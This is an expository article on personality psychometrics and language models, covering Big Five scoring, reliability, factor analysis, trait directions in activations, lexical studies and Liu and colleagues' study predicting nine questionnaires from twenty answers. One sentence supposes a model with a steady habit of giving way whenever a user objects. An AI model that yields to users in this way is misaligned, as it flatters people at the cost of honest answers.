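# Personality structure in language models: what they represent and how much they recover from a few answers

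## Traits, questionnaires and the three questions asked of language models

Psychologists describe character in terms of traits, lasting tendencies such as sociability or proneness to worry, which they measure mainly with questionnaires. A large language model, the program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns to predict the next piece of text from a vast amount of writing, much of it about what people are like. Researchers have therefore started giving these models personality questionnaires. Some want to know how much a model has learned about people, others want to know whether it has a character of its own, and a few look inside the model for the numbers that represent traits.

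In *From Five Dimensions to Many*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) gave several models 816 people's ratings of twenty short statements and had the models fill in nine other questionnaires, on matters such as stress, coping and anxiety, as each person. The simulated answers correlated with one another much as the real ones did. The models may have worked out what each person was like, or they may have only applied general knowledge of which traits go together. Or they may have just matched similar wording, which requires no knowledge of psychology, since anyone who agrees with "I have frequent mood swings" will probably agree with other sentences about feeling bad. The study also leaves open what the models themselves are like, because they were answering as other people. Distinguishing these possibilities requires some vocabulary from the theory of psychological tests and a little knowledge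 of how models work.

### Items, scales and the Big Five

An item is one statement that a respondent rates, often from 1 (very inaccurate) to 5 (very accurate). A scale is a set of items whose ratings add up to one score. The most widely used scales measure the Big Five, five broad traits that psychologists derived by analysing the words people use to describe one another. The items below come from the Mini-IPIP, a twenty-item questionnaire with four items per trait. The International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), a public collection of test items, prints the questionnaire in full.

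| Trait | People who score high tend to be | Sample item | Reverse-scored item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | imaginative, with wide interests | Have a vivid imagination | Am not interested in abstract ideas |
| Conscientiousness | organised and dutiful | Get chores done right away | Make a mess of things |
| Extraversion | talkative, energetic, assertive | Am the life of the party | Don't talk a lot |
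| Agreeableness | kind and cooperative | Sympathize with others' feelings | Am not really interested in others |
| Neuroticism | anxious, moody, easily irritated | Have frequent mood swings | Am relaxed most of the time |

Agreement with a reverse-scored item counts against the trait. On a five-point scale, the scorer subtracts the rating from 6 before adding it to the total. Suppose someone gives "Am the life of the party" a 2, "Talk to a lot of different people at parties" a 3, "Don't talk a lot" a 4 and "Keep in the background" a 5. The last two items are reverse-scored, so their ratings become 2 and 1, and the extraversion score is 8 in a possible range of 4 to 20.

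Reverse scoring helps keep a habit of agreeing with every statement from distorting the results. A respondent who answers 4 to all four extraversion items gets 4 + 4 + 2 + 2 = 12, the exact midpoint, instead of a misleadingly high 16. It works less well for openness, because IPIP's scoring key has one ordinary item and three reversed ones. The same respondent scores 10, which wrongly suggests slightly low openness.

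Liu and colleagues print the same five sample items in their prompt, but their paper cites a different questionnaire, the IPIP-BFM-20. Topolewska, Skimina and colleagues (2014), in *The Short IPIP-BFM-20 Questionnaire for Measuring the Big Five*, shortened it from the same fifty-item questionnaire as the Mini-IPIP. It shares twelve of its twenty items with the Mini-IPIP, but not "Have a vivid imagination".

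### Correlations and the trait network

A correlation, written *r*, measures how closely two scores move together across people. It is the average, over everyone, of the product of each person's two scores, with each score expressed as the number of standard deviations (a measure of typical spread) above or below its average. It lies between −1 and 1. At 0, a straight-line relationship gives no help in predicting one score from the other.

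A correlation matrix shows the correlations between every pair of traits at once. The small one below comes from Topolewska and colleagues, who tested 903 people in Poland aged 16 to 83. Their questionnaire scores neuroticism in reverse, as emotional stability, which flips the sign of its correlations with the other traits but changes nothing else.

| | Neuroticism | Extraversion | Conscientiousness |
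|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | 1 | −.24 | −.08 |
| Extraversion | −.24 | 1 | −.02 |
| Conscientiousness | −.08 | −.02 | 1 |

The diagonal is always 1 and the two halves mirror each other, so three traits yield three distinct correlations, and *n* traits yield *n*(*n* − 1)/2. More neurotic people in this sample were somewhat less extraverted. Someone one standard deviation higher in neuroticism than another person should, on average, be about a quarter of a standard deviation lower in extraversion. Conscientiousness is nearly unrelated to either trait.

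From here on, "trait network" means a pattern of this kind over many traits or items. Psychologists also speak of a nomological or nomothetic network, an idea that goes back to Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. Their network was broader than a trait network. They wanted to know how to show that a test measures an attribute, such as anxiety, for which no single standard measure exists. They proposed that the attribute gets its meaning from an interlocking system of laws that relate observable things to each other, attributes to observable things, or attributes to other attributes.

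In their example, test X correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. X might therefore measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Further studies find that X correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and .68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. These later findings count against ambition, and the whole pattern, including the near-zero correlations, supports anxiety. A correlation matrix is only part of such a network, because the correlations alone don't show why two scales move together. A program could therefore reproduce the matrix with or without having anything that resembles the theory.

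### Reliability and the correction for attenuation

People misread items, click carelessly and answer on bad days. Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that does not come from random error of this sort. The usual estimate is Cronbach's alpha, which rises with the number of items and with how strongly they correlate. For *n* items with equal spread and an average correlation *r̄* between them,

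α = *n r̄* / (1 + (*n* − 1) *r̄*).

Shortening a questionnaire generally lowers its alpha. Four items that correlate .32 on average give an alpha of .65, whereas ten such items would give .82. Topolewska and colleagues obtained alphas from .61 to .82 for their four-item scales across two halves of their sample, and Donnellan, Oswald and colleagues (2006), in *The Mini-IPIP Scales*, reported values at or above .60. A high alpha does not always indicate a better scale, because near-duplicate items can easily inflate it. Topolewska and colleagues dropped "Change my mood a lot" because it was too similar to "Have frequent mood swings", although their selection procedure had ranked it slightly above its replacement.

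Random error weakens correlations. The psychologist Charles Spearman worked this out in 1904, in a paper that, as Revelle (2014), in *Charles Spearman*, recounts, split every observed score into a true score and an error. Since only the true parts of two scores have anything to do with each other, the observed correlation is smaller than the true one, or "attenuated". To undo the damage, divide by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

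true *r* = observed *r* / √(reliability of X × reliability of Y).

The correlation between neuroticism and extraversion was −.24, and the two scales had alphas of .70 and .78 in the half of the Polish sample that Topolewska and colleagues used for checking. Dividing −.24 by the square root of the product of the alphas (√.546 = .739) gives −.32, so the relation would look about a third stronger with perfect measurement. This correction assumes that the errors on the two scales are independent. If one bad night's sleep pushes both scores the same way, the observed correlation may already be too high (not negative enough).

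This matters for simulated people because a model's answers can be more consistent than human ones. Liu and colleagues found a mean alpha of .87 in their models' answers and .75 in people's. Two groups with identical true correlations could still show different observed correlations because one group answers more consistently.

### Factors, components and comparisons between groups

Twenty items give 190 pairwise correlations, too many to take in by eye. Factor analysis models them with a few unobserved variables, called factors. It treats each item as a weighted sum of the factors plus a remainder specific to that item, and the weights are called the item's loadings. When Topolewska and colleagues analysed the fifty-item parent questionnaire, "Am the life of the party" had a loading of .72 on the extraversion factor, .21 on the openness factor and close to zero on the other three. Researchers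 group items that load on the same factor, which is how they arrived at the Big Five.

Principal component analysis is a simpler, related method. It finds the weighted sum of the variables that varies most across cases, then the next such sum uncorrelated with the first, and so on. It does not assume that anything hidden causes the scores, and it does not separate out error. For the three-trait matrix above, the first component consists mostly of low neuroticism and high extraversion and accounts for about 42% of the total variation. If the three traits were unrelated, each component would account for 33%.

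A further check is measurement invariance, which is evidence that a test means the same thing in two groups. Configural invariance requires that the items fall into the same clusters in both groups, and metric invariance also requires that the loadings match. "Like order" might belong with the conscientiousness items in both groups but load strongly in one and weakly in the other. The same score would then reflect a different mixture of tendencies in each group. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) tested invariance between humans and digital twins, which are models prompted with facts about a real person so that they answer as that person. On the first of two personality inventories, the twins' items often clustered at least partly as the humans' did. The loadings did not match in any comparison between twins and humans.

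### Activations and directions

To study what happens inside a language model before it answers a questionnaire, researchers read the model's internal numbers. The model first cuts text into short pieces and turns each piece into a long list of numbers, often several thousand. The list then passes through a series of processing steps, called layers, and each layer adjusts it based on the surrounding text. The model uses the last list to compute the probability of each possible next piece. The list at a given layer is called an activation. It is a vector, or a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list.

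To find a trait direction for extraversion, a researcher can run the model on many texts that show outgoing characters and many that show withdrawn ones, average the activations in each set, and subtract the withdrawn average from the outgoing one. Activations have thousands of numbers, but if they had only two, the outgoing texts might average (3, 1) and the withdrawn ones (1, 2), which would make the direction (2, −1). The researcher can then score a new text by multiplying each number in its activation by the matching number in the direction and adding the results. A text with activation (2.5, 1) scores 2 × 2.5 − 1 × 1 = 4. The outgoing average scores 5 and the withdrawn average 0, so the new text is much closer to the outgoing end.

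Researchers can also compare two trait directions using the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. A correlation is also a cosine, of the angle between two columns of scores after subtracting each column's average. Researchers can therefore check how far a table of cosines between trait directions agrees with a table of human correlations.

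### Knowledge, representation and traits of the model's own

One of the three questions is what information a model contains about human personality. Researchers test this by comparing the model's answers about people with data from real people. The comparison provides little evidence if the human data could have been in the model's training data, or if a program that only matches wording does about as well.

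How the model represents personality internally is a question about its activations. Researchers need to show that the activation directions for different traits relate to one another roughly as the traits do in human data or human judgement. To show that the model uses this arrangement, they also have to shift an activation along a trait direction and check whether the text changes as expected.

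The remaining question is whether a model has stable traits of its own. Research on this starts from self-report, in which the model answers a questionnaire about itself without imitating a person. These answers are easy to collect, and most of the work is in validating them. They should stay consistent when the questions are reworded, reverse-scored items should come out reversed, and the items should cluster as the scale's author intended. Most importantly, the score should predict how the model behaves outside the questionnaire. Cronbach and Meehl already held that a test has definite limits if scores change greatly when people are told to impress an employer instead of telling the truth. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists inconsistent handling of reverse-scored items and a bias towards socially desirable answers among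 the known problems with models.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. A model can predict how anxious people fill in a stress questionnaire without being anxious in any sense, just as a clinician can describe panic accurately without being prone to it. A model with an internal direction for cruelty is not necessarily cruel, since it needs some way of representing cruelty to follow a novel with a villain in it. What a model knows about personality also doesn't establish how it represents personality. Zhang and Ma point out that people and models may give similar answers while the underlying concepts have different neighbours, so "aging", for example, may have different associations in a model than in people. A model could also have a steady habit, such as giving way whenever a user objects, that no questionnaire written for people was designed to measure.

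Li and colleagues similarly distinguish models that assess people, models that simulate people and models that are themselves assessed, and they warn against conflating the three. Assessing and simulating both rely on what a model has learned about people. This section uses a different division because theirs has no separate category for internal representation.

### Getting the pattern right and getting the person right

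On the question of knowledge, a model can be right in two ways. A structure-level comparison compares the full set of correlations in the simulated answers with the full set in the human answers. Individual-level accuracy is whether the model's prediction for a particular person matches what that person answered.

A model can reproduce the correlations among questionnaires without predicting how particular people answer them. Suppose a model fills in nine questionnaires for each of 816 people, and someone then shuffles the names. The correlations among the questionnaires stay exactly the same, because each simulated set of answers is still intact, but the answers are now worthless as predictions about named people. A model can also predict individual scores fairly well and still get the correlations wrong. For example, a program that set both the stress score and the anxiety score from the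 neuroticism items alone would make a fair guess at each score for most people, but its two sets of guesses would correlate perfectly, which real stress and anxiety scores do not.

Liu and colleagues prefer the structure-level comparison because the accuracy of individual predictions is limited for reasons unrelated to the language model. Their concern is reasonable, since if Big Five scores account for only 9% of the variation in another scale, even the best linear prediction from them will correlate only .30 with the real scores. Researchers should still evaluate individual predictions, but they should also measure this limit, for instance by fitting a statistical model to the same people's answers, and report how close the language model comes to it.

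A good score for predicting someone's answers does not prove insight into that person. Cronbach and Meehl describe tests of "empathy" that scored a judge on how well he predicted the questionnaire answers of someone he had briefly observed. A mathematical analysis showed that these scores depended on several attributes of the judge that affected how he saw anybody. The same problem arises with language models. In one of Zhang and Ma's studies, digital twins reached an average accuracy of 68 to 72% over seventeen decision tasks. But when each item was correlated across people, most correlations between people's answers and their twins' were below .30, and for about half the tasks they were no better than a random baseline. Correlations within a person, across items, were much higher. A twin can do well on that measure from general knowledge of which statements nearly everybody endorses and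 which hardly anybody does, with very little information about the person it is meant to copy.

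## Trait structure recovered from words alone

Ordinary vocabulary contains some of this general knowledge about people, and psychologists were extracting trait structure from words long before language models existed. They relied on the lexical hypothesis, which holds that the differences between people that matter most in daily life end up as words, so that a dictionary contains a rough inventory of personality.

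### From a dictionary to the Big Five

In 1936 the psychologists Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert counted 17,953 English terms that describe people, too many for anyone to rate themselves on. *Deep Lexical Hypothesis* (Cutler and Condon, 2022) describes how later researchers cut the list to a few hundred words, asked people to rate themselves or someone they knew on each word, and reduced the resulting correlations to a few factors or components. The largest set in use had 1,710 adjectives, and only about 300 students rated it. One of the foundations of the Big Five, a 1996 analysis by Gerard Saucier and Lewis Goldberg, used 435 familiar adjectives, 507 self-ratings and 392 ratings of other people.

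Researchers usually relied on their own judgement to decide which words were synonyms, too obscure or irrelevant, and these choices can change the factors. The number five was also debatable. In Saucier and Goldberg's data, five components account for only 22.4% of the variation, and the first three look much the same whether or not the analyst also extracts the last two, neuroticism and openness. Goldberg wrote that he had wrestled for a decade with conflicting evidence for three factors and for five.

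### Replacing the raters with a language model

Cutler and Condon used the same 435 adjectives but no human ratings. They put each adjective into a sentence like "Those close to me say I have a ___ ___ and condescending personality" and gave it to DeBERTa, a Microsoft language model that fills in blanks. To fill the blanks, DeBERTa has to compute what kind of word would fit beside the adjective. It represents each blank as a list of 1,024 numbers. Cutler and Condon averaged the two lists for each adjective, then correlated the averaged lists for every pair of adjectives, as a psychologist correlates two columns of ratings.

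The 435 adjectives make 94,395 pairs. The model's correlation had the same sign as the human one in 75.1% of them, and most of the disagreements involved human correlations too close to zero to have a reliable sign. Agreement was high among the statistically significant human correlations, but it was at most 91%, not the roughly 96% that Cutler and Condon report. Pairs with a significant human correlation and the opposite sign in the model made up 4.5% of the total. Fewer than half of all pairs can have been significant, because the median correlation was .069 in size and, with 899 ratings, a correlation must exceed about .086 to pass their threshold.

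The congruence coefficient, which is the cosine between two columns of loadings, measures how similar two components are. The first three components scored .89, .79 and .79 against the human ones. By the paper's standard, values from .85 to .94 indicate fair similarity, so only the first component qualifies. Still, the three are close to agreeableness, extraversion and conscientiousness. "Amiable", "sincere" and "kind" load on the first component, the second contrasts "impetuous" and "excitable" with "sedate" and "reserved", and the third contrasts "exacting" and "strict" with "lax" and "gullible". Neuroticism and openness didn't separate. The fourth component mixed "emotional" and "melancholic" with "philosophical" and "complex", and only seven words loaded mainly on the fifth.

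Cutler and Condon had tried many models and sentences before settling on these, so they also measured how much the choices mattered. Seven of eight sentences, including one about in-laws and one about an arch enemy, produced the same first three components, as did the full Allport and Odbert list. The choice of model mattered more, and one model built to detect toxic comments yielded a single dimension. None of the eighteen models recovered neuroticism or openness as a separate component.

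Cutler and Condon conclude that the case for counting these two among the broadest traits now looks weaker. But we would also expect their result if raters know things about people's moods and interests that don't show up in how writers use adjectives.

### Five factors from invented authors

Two years later, Suh, Moon and colleagues (2024), in *Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models*, reported finding all five. They gave models from the Llama 3 and Mixtral families 208 personal stories, one at a time, and asked for one adjective to describe each story's author. They then recorded the logarithm of the probability (the log-probability) that the model would answer with each of 100 adjectives that Goldberg had compiled. When a model splits an adjective into several pieces, the adjective's log-probability is the sum of the pieces' log-probabilities.

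Language models give common words higher probabilities than rare ones, whatever the story. In one Llama model, "introverted" had an average log probability of −5.7 (about 1 in 300), while "unenvious" averaged −20.0 (about 1 in 500 million). Suh and colleagues subtracted each adjective's average to leave only the differences between stories. If "unenvious" scored −18 for a story, its adjusted score would be +2, meaning that the word suits that story's author unusually well.

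This gives a table *X* with a row for each story and a column for each adjective. Singular value decomposition splits it into three parts:

*X* = *U* Σ *V*ᵀ.

Each column of *V* holds the weights of the 100 adjectives on one dimension, and the matching column of *U* holds each story's position on it. Σ contains each dimension's singular value. A dimension's share of the variance is its squared singular value divided by the sum of all the squares, so singular values of 3 and 1 would give shares of 90% and 10%. On a table with centred columns, this is the same calculation as principal component analysis. The first five dimensions accounted for 74.3% of the variance, and the singular values dropped sharply after the fifth.

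Suh and colleagues matched the dimensions, in order of size, to extraversion, openness, agreeableness, neuroticism and conscientiousness. Some of the matches are loose. "Careless" has the largest weight on the extraversion dimension, ahead of "energetic". The top ten words on the openness dimension include "anxious", "introverted" and "withdrawn" but no openness adjective, and "deep" has the same sign as "shallow".

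Suh and colleagues then used each story's position to guess whether its author was high or low on each trait. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, the guesses were right 79% of the time on average, where chance is about 50%. A regression on the same log-probabilities reached 91%, compared with 87% for a fine-tuned version of DeBERTa and 70% for GPT-4 when asked directly. But the regression learned from stories labelled with the right answers. The improvement they report over earlier methods came from this regression, and the decomposition alone did worse than the fine-tuned DeBERTa.

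The stories also came from a language model. GPT-4 wrote them in character, under instructions such as to be extroverted, agreeable and closed to experience. The instructions covered all 32 combinations of high and low on the five traits, with ten stories for each, and a filter then removed stories that mentioned the traits outright. The stories therefore varied by design on five independent traits, and Goldberg had chosen the adjectives to mark those same five. Any model that reads well should produce five large dimensions from such material. The experiment shows that one model can recover the character instructions given to another, which is impressive. But it is weak evidence that language by itself contains five factors, and Cutler and Condon, who built no traits into their sentences, found three.

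*Applying psychometrics to large language model simulated populations* later repeated a lexical study with language-model agents in place of people, looking for the six traits of the HEXACO model, a rival to the Big Five that adds honesty-humility. Each agent was scored from the lexical analysis and again from a 100-item questionnaire. The two scores correlated between .81 and .93 in absolute value for honesty-humility, extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness, but only .69 for emotionality and .45 for openness. Cutler and Condon found weaknesses in roughly the same traits. Since the same agents supplied both scores, the correlations measure how consistent the agents are, not how closely they resemble humans.

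### Predicting correlations between questionnaire items

Questionnaires mostly use sentences, and Hommel and Arslan describe a difficulty with these in *Language models accurately infer correlations between psychological items and scales*. A sentence model turns a whole statement into one vector, called an embedding, and the cosine between two embeddings measures how similar the statements are. In the off-the-shelf model Hommel and Arslan started from, "I am the life of the party" has a cosine of .32 with "I make friends easily" and .35 with "I keep in the background". These cosines reflect the shared topic of social life, but not that the last statement is the opposite of the first. Shared filler words also distort the similarities. "I often feel blue" comes out almost as close to "I often forget to put things back in their proper place" as to another item about depression.

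They corrected this in two rounds of training. First, they took about 570,000 sentence pairs that other researchers had labelled as agreeing, contradicting or neutral, and made the similarity negative for the contradicting pairs. For example, the similarity between "The moon is shining" and "it is a sunny day" went from .46 to −.46. They then trained the model, which they named SurveyBot3000, on 74,339 correlations between items in real survey data.

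The main test compared SurveyBot3000's predicted correlations for 30,135 item pairs, posted before any answers were collected, with the correlations in the answers of 387 Americans. The predicted and actual correlations between items correlated .59, against .33 for the off-the-shelf model. For correlations between whole scales, where the quirks of single items partly cancel, the figures were .84 and .50. SurveyBot3000 did best on items about work (.75) and worst on items about attitudes (.34).

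Only the off-the-shelf figures come from wording alone. SurveyBot3000 has no information about any individual, but it was trained on thousands of correlations from real respondents' answers. This training may not be necessary for handling opposites. *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (2025) processed ordinary embeddings in a way that yields negative correlations without fine-tuning, and recovered the structure of a questionnaire on human values. Similarly, a team at the University of Cologne found that language models could use the wording of four clinical questionnaires to recover which symptoms tend to occur together in more than 50,000 completed forms.

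General chatbots can also estimate a correlation when asked. *AI can outperform humans in predicting correlations between personality items* (Schoenegger, Greenberg and colleagues, 2025) compared estimates for 249 item pairs from GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, two leading models of 2024, with those from 254 laypeople and 272 academics and graduate students in psychology and related fields. The study also tested PersonalityMap, a specialised network trained on nearly a million item pairs, none of which involved the test items. The table gives the average error of a single predictor and the correlation between true values and each group's median estimates for each pair.

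| Predictor | Average error, single predictor | Correlation with true values, pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | .29 | .88 |
| Experts | .20 | .90 |
| GPT-4o | .14 | .78 |
| Claude 3 Opus | .11 | .80 |
| PersonalityMap | .07 | .91 |

Claude's average error was lower than that of about 95% of the experts, but the pooled laypeople ranked the pairs better. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the language models are good at estimating how large such correlations usually are, while people are better at judging which pairs are more strongly correlated. Pooling also helped the humans more, because it averaged at least sixteen people for each pair but only three nearly identical runs of each chatbot.

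Claude's score of .80 doesn't show that it is better than SurveyBot3000, which scored .59. Schoenegger and colleagues drew equal numbers of clearly negative, near-zero and clearly positive pairs, and a wide spread of true values tends to raise this kind of score. The items also came from a published inventory that may have been in the chatbots' training data, although the team could not find the individual correlations published anywhere.

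### Questionnaires that nobody had answered before

One way to avoid the problem of remembered data is to write new items. Rotem Monsa, Aviv Zohar and Shahar Arzy had GPT-4 do this in a study published in *iScience* in 2026. According to The Jerusalem Post, GPT-4 wrote one questionnaire from the DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, and another from an astrology textbook. The items "often suspects others' motives" and "finds it easy to trust people", for example, came from the section on paranoid personality disorder. GPT-4 then predicted the answers, and 600 people filled in both questionnaires along with a standard Big Five inventory.

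TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT isn't just predicting words anymore* reports that GPT-4's predictions of the average answer to each item correlated .71 with the real averages for the DSM-5 questionnaire and .85 for the astrological one. An average only reflects how popular a statement is, so the predicted correlations between items are more relevant to trait structure. These matched the real correlations at .74 and .69.

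The astrology questionnaire was a negative control. Its items were meant to group by astrological element, but they formed broader groups resembling familiar personality traits. GPT-4 nevertheless predicted the correlations between these items nearly as well as it did for the psychiatric questionnaire. Predicting correlations well is therefore no evidence that a questionnaire measures what its author intended. Such predictions require only a sense of which statements the same people will endorse, and a reader can get much of that from the statements themselves.

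### The systematic distortion hypothesis

That possibility also raises a problem for the human data. If laypeople can work out which items correlate just by reading them, they may be doing the same when they rate someone. The anthropologists Richard Shweder and Roy D'Andrade argued this in the 1970s. Their systematic distortion hypothesis, as Romer and Revelle (1984) summarise it in *Personality Traits*, holds that correlations between ratings made from memory depend more on how similar the categories are in meaning than on how often the behaviours occurred together, in which case personality traits would be largely a fiction.

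Suppose a man remembers that a colleague talked a lot at a meeting but not whether she told jokes. When a form asks about both, he fills the gap with what usually goes with "talkative". If enough raters do this, talking and joking will correlate across the sample even if a video of the meetings would show no relation. Researchers can check for this by comparing the correlations in remembered ratings with those in records made on the spot and with judgements of how similar the words are. Shweder and D'Andrade held that the remembered ratings looked more like the word judgements than the on-the-spot records.

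Romer and Revelle reply that meaning cannot be kept out of the on-the-spot records either, because observing behaviour logically involves meaning, just as recalling it does. An observer who writes down that someone insulted a waiter has also seen that person being unfriendly. The two descriptions go together because of what the words mean, but both are also true of what happened, so overlap in meaning is not in itself a distortion.

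Semin and Greenslade offer a narrower reply in *Differential Contributions of Linguistic Factors to Memory-Based Ratings*. They separate verbs that describe behaviour from adjectives that describe traits, and argue that similarity of meaning affects only the adjectives. If they are right, Shweder and D'Andrade's criticism applies most to studies built on adjectives, such as those of Cutler and Condon and of Suh and colleagues, and less to an item such as "Get chores done right away".

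It is also possible that beliefs about traits came from observing people. Stolier, Hehman and Freeman (2020) asked people questions such as whether kind people are often intelligent, and found evidence that people learn such beliefs partly from the actual structure of personality. A rater who fills a gap in memory with such a belief may well guess correctly.

Cutler and Condon address Shweder and D'Andrade's hypothesis in a footnote. They say their finding is different, that ratings organise traits much as word meanings do, which is what the lexical hypothesis predicts. This is fair, but the agreement can settle little, because both hypotheses expect ratings and word meanings to match. The lexical hypothesis treats the structure of meaning as a record of how people differ, while Shweder and D'Andrade treat it as a contaminant. Cutler and Condon also grant that most of the signal raters share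 seems to be semantic.

A language model that matches human ratings inherits this ambiguity, whether the match lies in its answers or in the trait directions among its activations. It may have learned how people behave, or it may have learned the same associations between words that the raters were relying on. Researchers can narrow this down by measuring how much of the match wording alone explains, and Liu and colleagues included a baseline of this kind. Suppose a model's correlations agree with the human ones at .80, and both agree with a table of wording similarity at .75. The agreement that remains after removing the part that wording accounts for is the partial correlation,

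(.80 − .75 × .75) / (1 − .75²) = .2375 / .4375 = .54.

Even this figure is hard to interpret. A crude measure of similarity, like the one that could not distinguish the life of the party from someone in the background, removes too little of the overlap in meaning, while a very good one may remove too much, since some statements are similar in meaning because the behaviours they describe go together. Pairs of statements on unrelated subjects are a cleaner test. *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?* (2025) examined whether GPT-4o could predict correlations between attitudes without relying on similar wording, and concluded that language models capture important parts of the deeper structure of belief.

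Some causes of correlation leave little trace in wording. *SEMbeddings* lists social, environmental, contextual and genetic influences among the things that a model cannot detect directly from the meaning of items. If human ratings are partly a product of word meaning, comparing a model with those ratings cannot show how much information it holds about behaviour. Measuring that would require records of what people did, made by observers or instruments that don't rely on anyone's memory of what a person is like.

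## Predicting nine questionnaires from twenty Big Five answers

SurveyBot3000 and the chatbots that estimated correlations had no information about any particular person. In a study presented in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, Liu and colleagues gave models one person's answers to a Big Five questionnaire and asked them to predict that person's answers to nine other questionnaires. They concluded that language models are capable of "genuine psychological reasoning". Their main results are strong, but a simpler explanation fits most of them. A model may have learned roughly how each of the five traits relates to stress, resilience and so on, and apply the same rule to everyone.

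### The participants and the questionnaires

The 816 participants filled in the questionnaires online in China during the COVID-19 pandemic. They appear to be the same people who took part in a study by Lu, Lu and colleagues (2023). That study, *Prediction From Minimal Experience*, asked people in China in February 2020 to forecast how long the epidemic would last. Two researchers worked on both studies. Lu and colleagues recruited adults through an online pool at Beijing Normal University and paid them 10 yuan for a half-hour session of questionnaires. Of the 1,039 people who finished, 816 remained after Lu and colleagues removed 223 who failed a check, for instance by missing an instruction to choose a particular answer or by giving a minimum duration for the epidemic that was longer than their maximum.

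The Big Five questionnaire was the twenty-item IPIP-BFM-20. The other nine yield 21 scores.

| Questionnaire | Scores |
|---|---|
| Perceived Stress Scale | stress |
| Simplified Coping Style Questionnaire | positive coping, negative coping |
| State-Trait Anxiety Inventory (trait part) | lasting tendency to be anxious |
| Self-Compassion Scale | self-kindness, common humanity, mindfulness, self-criticism, isolation, over-identification, self-compassion |
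| Connor-Davidson Resilience Scale | tenacity, strength, optimism |
| Intolerance of Uncertainty Scale | prospective anxiety, inhibitory anxiety |
| Emotion Regulation Questionnaire | reappraisal (changing how one thinks about a situation), suppression (hiding feelings) |
| Risk Perception and Behavior Questionnaire | two risk scores |
| Future Time Perspective Scale | outlook on the future |

### The role-play task

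Liu and colleagues asked the model to role-play each participant, listing that person's twenty answers in the form "You are the life of the party: Disagree". They then asked it to rate each item of another questionnaire, such as "I keep my emotions to myself", which is rated from 1 to 7. The prompt included no examples of how anyone had answered the second questionnaire and no information about the participant's age, sex or circumstances.

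The team tested twelve configurations of seven models from 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GLM-4.5, GPT-5, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-235B. Five of the models ran in both a standard mode and a reasoning mode, in which the model writes out its thinking before it answers.

### Comparing the two sets of correlations

For the structure-level comparison, Liu and colleagues computed correlations across the 816 people, such as the one between neuroticism and perceived stress. They then replaced the real stress scores with the model's predictions and computed the correlation again. The neuroticism scores are the same both times because they come from the answers in the prompt. Five traits and 21 scores give up to 105 pairs of correlations, each with one human and one simulated value.

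The last step is to plot the simulated values against the human ones and fit a straight line:

simulated *r* = *a* + *k* × human *r*.

The numbers below are invented to show how this works.

| Trait and target score | Human *r* | Simulated *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism and stress | .50 | .60 |
| Neuroticism and optimism | −.40 | −.50 |
| Conscientiousness and tenacity | .30 | .60 |
| Extraversion and suppression | −.20 | −.40 |
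| Openness and outlook on the future | .10 | .10 |

The best line through these five points has a slope *k* of 1.40 and an intercept *a* of almost zero, so the simulated correlations are about 40% too strong overall. R², the share of the variation in the simulated correlations that the line accounts for, is .94. It is below 1 because some points lie off the line; for conscientiousness and tenacity, for example, the line gives .42 and the simulated value is .60. R² depends only on how closely the points follow the line, so halving every simulated correlation would halve *k* and leave R² unchanged.

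### How closely the patterns matched

Liu and colleagues report in the conference abstract that R² exceeded .88 for the models. The table gives their more detailed results for Gemini 2.5 Flash and for a baseline that used only similarity of wording.

| Comparison with human correlations | R² | Slope *k* |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, Big Five traits with target scores | .92 | 1.42 |
| Gemini, target scores with one another | .91 | 1.41 |
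| Wording baseline | .52 | .99 |

Conventional statistical models that learned from the participants' answers to the nine questionnaires did only somewhat better than the language models, which saw none of those answers.

The second row is mostly a consequence of the first, though Liu and colleagues give it particular weight. They argue that a model which also gets the correlations among the target scores right has built a coherent network, not just learned how inputs map to outputs. But every simulated score derives from the same twenty answers, so if a program raises both its stress and its anxiety predictions for people with high neuroticism, the two predictions will correlate automatically.

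Two variations of the task hardly changed Gemini's slope. It was 1.41 when the researchers shuffled the twenty Big Five items and 1.42 when they asked for one target item at a time. In the second variation the model could not adjust its answers to fit one another, so the pattern does not depend on seeing a whole questionnaire at once. Liu and colleagues also take this stability as evidence that Gemini understands the items rather than just matching their wording, but a program that only matched wording would be just as stable. Their own baseline is a weighted sum of the twenty answers, so shuffling them does not change its result.

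### Accuracy for individual people

The predictions for individual people were much less impressive. For each target score, Liu and colleagues correlated the predicted values with the real ones across participants, then averaged the correlations over all the scores. Given only the twenty answers, five models had average correlations between .37 (Gemini) and .44 (Claude). Squaring these averages gives the share of the variation between people that the predictions explain, which is 14% for Gemini and 20% for Claude. If the scores follow a bell curve, a model with this accuracy puts two randomly chosen participants in the right order on a given score about 62 to 65% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

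Both results can be true because a person's stress depends on much that a Big Five questionnaire leaves out, such as a sick parent or a bad month at work. These things make individual predictions worse, but their effects largely average out in the correlation between neuroticism and stress across 816 people.

Suppose that stress correlates .40 with neuroticism and −.30 with conscientiousness, that these two traits are uncorrelated, and that no other trait helps predict stress. The best linear prediction of stress from the two traits correlates √(.40² + .30²) = .50 with actual stress, so it leaves three quarters of the variation in stress unexplained. The predicted stress scores correlate .80 with neuroticism and −.60 with conscientiousness. Both correlations are twice the human ones, so the simulated correlations are too strong but preserve the human pattern perfectly.

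The structure-level comparison requires some information about individuals, since shuffling the names would remove any correlation between the simulated scores and the real Big Five scores. But a model needs only the average tendencies of anxious or conscientious people, and extra detail about a person may barely improve the result. Gemini's R² of .92 corresponds to a correlation of .96 between the two patterns. Using different people and questionnaires, Zhang and Ma found correlations of .96 to .98 for models that had much fuller records of each person.

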